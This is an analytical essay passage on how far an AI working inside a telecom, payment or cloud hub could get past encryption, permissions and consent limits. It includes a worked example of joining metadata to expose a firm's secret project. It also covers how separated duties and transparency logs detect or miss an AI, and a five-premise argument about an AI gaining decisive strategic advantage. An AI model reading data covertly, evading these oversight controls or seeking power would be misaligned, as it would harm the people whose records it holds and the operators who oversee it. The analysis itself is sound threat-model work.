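The film and restaurant tasks seem to be limited by a lack of data. Longer reasoning added about three percentage points for film fans, far less than having ten films in common instead of one. Restaurant payments leave out most of what determines where someone eats next, such as a friend's invitation, and the cardholder may not have decided yet.

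Flat scores don't prove that a model has extracted everything a record contains. PRAGMA's scores for recurring payments were flat, but CADENCE extracted much more from short payment histories by using knowledge of what the payments were. The comparison is loose because the two systems had different data and baselines. The transaction models are also small by the standards of language models, and newer language models have probably overtaken the ones from late 2025 that Lermen and colleagues used. Nobody has measured how many bits about a person's health or plans a typical payment history contains, so we don't know how close current models are to extracting all of it.

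A far more capable system would probably gain most from long histories and free text, especially where the answer depends on combining many weak clues or several datasets. Detecting money laundering is a good candidate, because a hub has the links between accounts that PRAGMA didn't use. The system would gain much less from sparse or carefully edited records. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best language models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, though they often succeeded with Wikipedia articles.

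AI analysis wouldn't help with some questions. Call records, for example, don't contain what a landlord and tenant agreed by phone, so even a perfect analyst could only guess at the agreement from what the two did afterwards, if the hub recorded that.

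## Whether an AI inside a hub could get past these limits

An AI working inside a hub probably couldn't break the encryption that limits what the hub can see. It would be more likely to get past the limits through flawed software, broad permissions, or customers who hand over readable text for AI features. Even then, one hub's records show only part of what a person or company is doing.

### A secret project seen from three hubs

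Suppose a bicycle maker with 400 employees is secretly developing an electric motor. Twelve engineers work on the motor in a rented workshop across town. They discuss it in an end-to-end encrypted app, buy parts with company purchasing cards, and run simulations on cloud machines. Three AIs each work for a different operator: the company's mobile carrier, its purchasing-card processor, and its cloud provider. Each AI can read only what its own operator can read.

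The carrier's AI would notice that twelve phones now spend the day near an antenna in another district instead of at head office, and that one of them has started calling a law firm that handles patents. The AI could work out who is on the team and when it formed, and guess that the team is inventing something.

The processor's AI would see payments to suppliers of magnets, copper wire and test equipment. Purchasing card transactions sometimes include itemised data, so it might also see how many magnets the company bought. It could reasonably guess that the company was building a motor, but the company might instead be repairing its factory machinery.

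The cloud provider's AI can read the design if the engineers use ordinary machines. If they use confidential machines and encrypt their files before uploading them, it sees little more than a growing archive and a lot of computing every night.

| Hub | What its AI sees | What it can infer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Where the phones are, whom they call, use of a messaging app | Who is on the team, when it formed, that patents matter | What the team is making |
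| Card processor | Suppliers, amounts, dates, sometimes the items | Probably a motor, and roughly what the parts cost | Who is working on it and why |
| Cloud provider, confidential machines | Size of files, hours of computing, login addresses | A large technical project and its busy periods | The subject and the results |
| Cloud provider, ordinary machines | Designs, simulation results, notes | What the motor is and how well it works | Conversations, and anything kept elsewhere |

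Joining the records would connect the people to the product. An engineer's phone is near a supplier's shop when someone uses a company card there, and the cloud logins come from the workshop's internet address. The joined records would also show the schedule. If the simulations stop in the same month that magnet orders rise from dozens to thousands, the company has probably finished the design and started production.

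Weak clues from different operators add up quickly. Suppose one in 100 companies like this one is developing a motor, and the carrier's evidence is 5 times as likely if this company is developing one as if it isn't. For the processor's evidence the factor is 20, and for the cloud provider's, which comes from confidential machines, it is 10. Separately, these clues would raise the probability to 5, 17 and 9 percent. Together they would raise it to 91 percent, because the factors multiply to 1,000. This assumes the clues are independent, which they may not be, since a contract to test another firm's motors would explain all three.

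The combined metadata still wouldn't reveal the motor's price, its performance or the board's doubts about it. An AI that could read one ordinary cloud machine would learn more about the motor than all three AIs could from metadata.

An AI confined to one hub can't combine the three hubs' records. Someone has to sell the records, merge the companies or order the operators to hand the records over. A government with authority over all three hubs is therefore better placed to combine them than any of the three AIs, which is the panopticon effect again. The example also assumes that somebody already suspects this company. An AI searching every customer for secret projects would raise many false alarms.

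### What holds each limit up

The limits on a hub's view differ in what would have to fail before an AI could get past them.

| Limit | What it depends on | What would remove it | What a more capable AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly | A faster method | It may find one, if one exists |
| Implementation | Software and chips without exploitable flaws | A flaw that nobody has fixed | It finds flaws faster, for attackers and defenders |
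| Organisation | Permissions, approvals and keys locked in hardware | A decision by the operator, or a failure of its controls | Operators have more reason to give it wide access |
| Consent | Users and companies that keep their text to themselves | A feature that needs the text | Such features become more useful |

Facts that never reached the hub are a separate matter. None of these failures would recover them.

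### Could an AI break the ciphers?

As far as is publicly known, nobody can break a well-implemented modern cipher, with or without AI. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had cracked 2048-bit RSA, an older public-key method still in wide use. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that no one has. Experts interviewed in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

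Greater intelligence alone is no reason to expect an AI to break encryption. A computer that tried a trillion 128-bit keys a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all. A more intelligent program would have just as many keys to try unless it found a shortcut, which it could do only if one exists. Saarinen (2026) makes the same point about AI and security flaws in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a talk to fellow cryptographers: "AI can't find bugs that aren't there."

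But nobody has proved that there are no shortcuts. Such a proof would also settle one of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics, by showing that P ≠ NP. People trust a cipher because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and AI has begun to test that trust.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, each at a cost of about $100,000. One weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which had passed two rounds of expert review for a US standard. The model worked on it for about 60 hours, with occasional direction from a researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of mathematics, and found a hidden symmetry in the structure behind HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup>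 operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction, and its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

The other attack targets AES, the cipher that protects most data once two devices share a key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a weakened version with seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack on that version, but it requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker, which would take 1.3 million years at a billion billion messages a second.

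The HAWK result is less alarming if people were already close to finding it. Daan van Gent, who had worked on attacking HAWK, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that in retrospect only one modest step was missing. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. That is fairly reassuring about AES, which experts have attacked since 2001, but less so about newer methods, on which few people have tried every known tool.

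Green also expects AES-like ciphers to resist attack better than public-key methods. Designers of ordinary ciphers can combine many messy operations that are hard to untangle. A public-key method needs a structured mathematical problem that is easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse without a secret. Few suitable problems are known, and Green thinks too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

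If every public-key method were broken but AES were not, hubs could get past some of these limits but not others. A carrier could read the web and messaging sessions it had recorded, because both start with a public-key exchange. A cloud provider still couldn't read files that a customer had encrypted with an AES key before uploading them.

On 30 November, Anthropic released a second set of results, about encryption already in use. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM, the key exchange that browsers have been adopting, and ML-DSA, a related signature standard. The attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, so guessing the 256-bit key that ML-KEM produces would be much faster. A panel of cryptographers found that the results gave ordinary computers no new way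 to break these methods. Three accompanying papers supported the security of this kind of encryption, but human mathematicians hadn't yet checked the proofs.

The theoretical attack still matters. One independent reviewer told NPR that the result was a surprise (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic said the findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the mathematics behind both standards (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but nobody knows whether it could ever become practical.

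AI companies may also know things they haven't published. The joint statement in which US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat to encryption doesn't identify the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed and that "it's a big deal". This is weak evidence of a practical break, but it does mean that "no known method" describes only what the public knows.

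AI has also helped refute a claimed attack. In June 2026, four researchers claimed that HAWK's keys could be recovered in polynomial time, which would have made even large keys breakable. Saarinen tried to build the attack with AI models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over two days. An essential step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a tiny version and in none of 51 attempts after he doubled its size. One of the paper's assumptions was wrong. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, later wrote that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and that one could imagine it breaking every cipher people have designed.

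Ling's worst case isn't absurd. Saarinen's AI experiments produced a method that solved one public code-breaking challenge in about six minutes on a laptop, although brute force would have taken roughly 2<sup>252</sup> steps. That estimate applied only to the crudest attack. But the method works only for particular settings, and Saarinen doesn't claim that it breaks Classic McEliece, the standardised system of the same family.

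A practical break of AES looks very unlikely, but a break of some newer public-key method looks quite possible. The usual advice to combine methods based on different mathematics would help against such a break.

### Flaws that AI has found in cryptographic software

A sound cipher gives little protection if the program that runs it has a serious mistake. The OpenSSL library is among the most closely examined programs in the world, but Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* reports that the security company AISLE found 20 new flaws in it with an AI system.

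| OpenSSL security release | Flaws announced | Flaws AISLE found |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| January 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 5 |

The count comes from the company itself, although Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes it with approval. Most of the January flaws were low-severity, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities*. Several could crash a program or exhaust its memory, but that alone doesn't let anyone read encrypted data.

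Mythos Preview found a more serious flaw in wolfSSL, a library used in billions of devices. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that the flaw, since fixed, could have let an attacker forge certificates. Such a flaw matters particularly at a hub, because a forged certificate is most useful to someone who already sits between the two ends of a connection, as the interceptor of jabber.ru did.

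The same scan covered more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent of them genuine and confirmed the model's severity rating for 62.4 percent. Maintainers therefore can't dismiss such reports as noise, though they still have to sort them.

Defenders have the same tools. OpenSSL accepted AISLE's own fixes for half of the flaws AISLE found. The makers of wolfSSL use AI to test their code and say they fix a reported flaw in 36 hours on average. According to Metz, a team at Google has used AI to prove mathematically that Signal's protocol is secure. The proof doesn't cover every line of the app, but it removes one possible source of flaws.

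Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend largely on how quickly people install fixes. Each fix leaves fewer flaws for anyone to find in the long run, but Anthropic reported in April 2026 that more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Browsers and phones usually update themselves within weeks, but card terminals, routers and factory equipment can run old software for years. An AI that knew of many flaws would therefore find the older parts of a network much easier to attack than the newer ones.

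### Permissions, separated duties and keys in hardware

An AI inside a hub has only the access it has been given, which may be far less than the operator's. A fraud model at a card processor, for example, doesn't need access to the vault that links tokens to card numbers.

Operators protect their most sensitive systems by dividing a task among several people so that no one can complete it alone. At a cloud provider, for example, an engineer might request access to a customer's machine, a manager might approve it, and a separate team might review the logs, which neither the engineer nor the manager can edit. An engineer who wanted to read customers' data would need the others to help or make a mistake.

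A hardware security module adds a physical barrier by keeping the key inside the device, so an AI with permission to use the key can't copy it and decrypt records somewhere else. The module or the service around it can also limit how many requests the AI makes. At 1,000 records an hour, decrypting a billion would take 114 years. The AI loses access once the operator withdraws its permission.

These controls restrain an AI much better than they restrain the operator, which writes the rules. They can weaken when AI takes over jobs that used to be divided among several people. If three reviewers each miss one bad request in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If the reviewers are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes, they could all miss close to one in ten. Separating duties therefore protects less when the same model requests access,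 approves it and reads the logs.

Commercial pressure works against narrow permissions too. An assistant with access to billing, network and customer records will solve more problems than one limited to billing, so managers have a good reason to widen its access each time it proves useful. Permissions also do not always work. The OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) records attacks in 2026 in which AI agents gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems.

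### When users hand over the text

Some of the most private data reaches an AI because a user wants help with it. A service that translates a phone call has to receive the speech. One that summarises a group chat needs the messages, and a shopping agent needs the item, the price and the deadline.

Such requests often contain the information that metadata lacks. A card network normally sees "shoe shop, $80". A shopping agent might receive "waterproof boots for a trip to Norway in March, under $100", which reveals a plan before the customer has spent anything. If the bicycle maker's engineers had an AI take notes at their meetings, the AI's provider could learn the motor's price and the board's doubts.

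Until about 2011, most cloud-connected devices uploaded their data as plaintext, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025). Messaging apps then began to encrypt conversations so that the service couldn't read them. AI features that run on a company's servers could partly undo that change, unless the company uses private AI services like those Apple and Meta have built and the user's device checks the attestation.

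Signal's objection also covers agents that run on the user's own device. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, has called AI agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*). An agent built into the operating system can read messages before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* reports that Whittaker accepts that the encryption remains mathematically sound, but she objects that agents bypass it.

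An early example was Microsoft's Recall, which regularly saved screenshots of a user's computer. In 404 Media's *Signal’s President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI*, Whittaker said these would include messages in Signal's desktop app. Microsoft later said it would leave Recall off unless users turned it on. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports that by June 2026 she was describing Microsoft's Copilot agents as a backdoor.

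Whittaker also worries about theft. In remarks quoted by Slashdot's *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026), she argued that encryption loses its value if an attacker can simply take over an agent's context window, the short-term memory that holds the text the model is working on.

That overstates the case somewhat. End-to-end encryption would still hide the messages from the carrier, Signal and anyone on the network, and an agent that keeps everything on the phone reveals nothing to its maker. A user may also reasonably decide that a good summary is worth the risk. But Whittaker is right that broad access to a device makes the agent another endpoint, and the user's decision also affects people who never agreed to it.

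An agent that sends a user's messages to a company also exposes the people that user talks to. If 30 percent of users have such an agent and are spread evenly, 51 percent of two-person conversations and 97 percent of ten-person groups include at least one of them. Someone who avoids AI features entirely would still have most of their group chats exposed.

### Why changes leave traces and reading mostly doesn't

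Customers can't detect an AI reading records that a hub already holds, because this changes nothing outside the hub. The hub's access logs may show that the AI opened a file. If opening such files is its job, the entry looks like any other, since the log doesn't record what the AI concluded from the file. Very large searches are easier to notice because they use a lot of computing, which someone has to pay for.

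A change to the service that makes more data readable usually has to reach a machine that the operator doesn't control. False certificates normally appear in Certificate Transparency logs, and key transparency can expose false messaging keys. Researchers can examine an altered app, and altered server software should produce a different attestation.

Those checks don't catch everything, but they make active interception riskier the more people it targets. If each target has a 1 percent chance of noticing, an interception of one person will probably stay secret. With 500 targets, the chance that at least one notices is 99.3 percent, assuming the chances are independent. An AI that tried to read everyone's encrypted messages would be far more likely to get caught than one that targeted a single person.

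Someone also has to notice the evidence of an interception and act on it. Evidence of the jabber.ru interception was public for six months before anyone looked at it. Passive reading leaves outsiders no such evidence, so they depend on the operator to limit what the AI can open.

### From a hub's view to decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Could an AI gain one from its position in a hub? The closest published argument among political scientists is about states. Farrell and Newman argue that a state with authority over a central hub, and with suitable domestic institutions, can use it to gather information, cut others off and force changes of policy. The following reconstruction extends that reasoning to an AI and adds the steps it would need:

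1. A hub's data would give anyone who understood all of it a major advantage over governments and companies.
2. An AI inside the hub could reach that data and understand it.
3. It could do so without anyone stopping it.
4. It could turn what it learned into power over events.
5. That power would be great and lasting enough that nobody could undo it.

The value of the data (premise 1) varies by hub. Metadata rarely reveals intentions or the terms of an agreement, and in the bicycle example no single set of metadata revealed the whole project. One can reply that knowing a little about everyone may be worth more than knowing everything about a few. A card network, for example, can watch demand shift across whole countries before official statistics appear, but this gives it a commercial advantage, which is far less than domination. The premise is most plausible for a cloud provider, whose ordinary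 machines hold the working documents of many thousands of organisations.

Permissions, client-side encryption and confidential machines all count against Premise 2, and no AI has an operator's whole view by default. But understanding the data that remains readable now takes little effort, and the operator can widen an AI's access by changing a few settings. Whether the premise holds therefore depends mostly on what operators choose to allow.

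Active steps are the obvious difficulty for premise 3, because they leave evidence on other people's machines. An AI could avoid this by only reading what it was allowed to read, and outsiders would have no way to tell. The AI would stay undetected only while it did nothing with the information. Using a secret can reveal that someone knows it, as when a rival launches the same motor a week early, although one such case could pass for coincidence.

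The main problem with premise 4 is that knowing something doesn't give an AI the ability to act on it. Farrell and Newman note that the United States, with its allies, can both draw information from the financial messaging network and cut other countries off from it. On the internet, it can obtain information from the big companies, but it lacks the domestic institutions to make them exclude other states. So even a superpower can see much more through a hub than it can control. An AI has no legal authority and would have to act through people, money or machines.

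But operators increasingly use AI to run services as well as analyse them. An AI that could decline payments or shut down cloud machines would have some of the power Farrell and Newman describe to exclude others. Staff would notice a large shutdown immediately and could take back control, unless they depended on the AI to run the system. Premise 4 is much stronger for an AI that operates a hub than for one that only reads its records.

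History is the best argument against premise 5. The United States has had privileged access to major hubs for decades and gained a great deal from it, but it hasn't achieved anything like complete control. Rivals build alternatives, users encrypt more, and customers leave a hub when the drawbacks of staying become too great. Someone who accepts the premise can answer that human analysts only ever read a small fraction of the traffic, and that an AI could exploit all of it before anyone adapted. This is possible, but nobody has shown it, and it relies on the assumption that rivals have no comparable AI.

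The conclusion needs all five premises. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 17 percent, and 70 percent seems too high for the last two. An AI that is confined to one hub and can only read data is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. The argument is much stronger if one organisation or government gives the same AI access to several hubs and lets it operate them, but in that case people would have given the AI most of the power before it acted.
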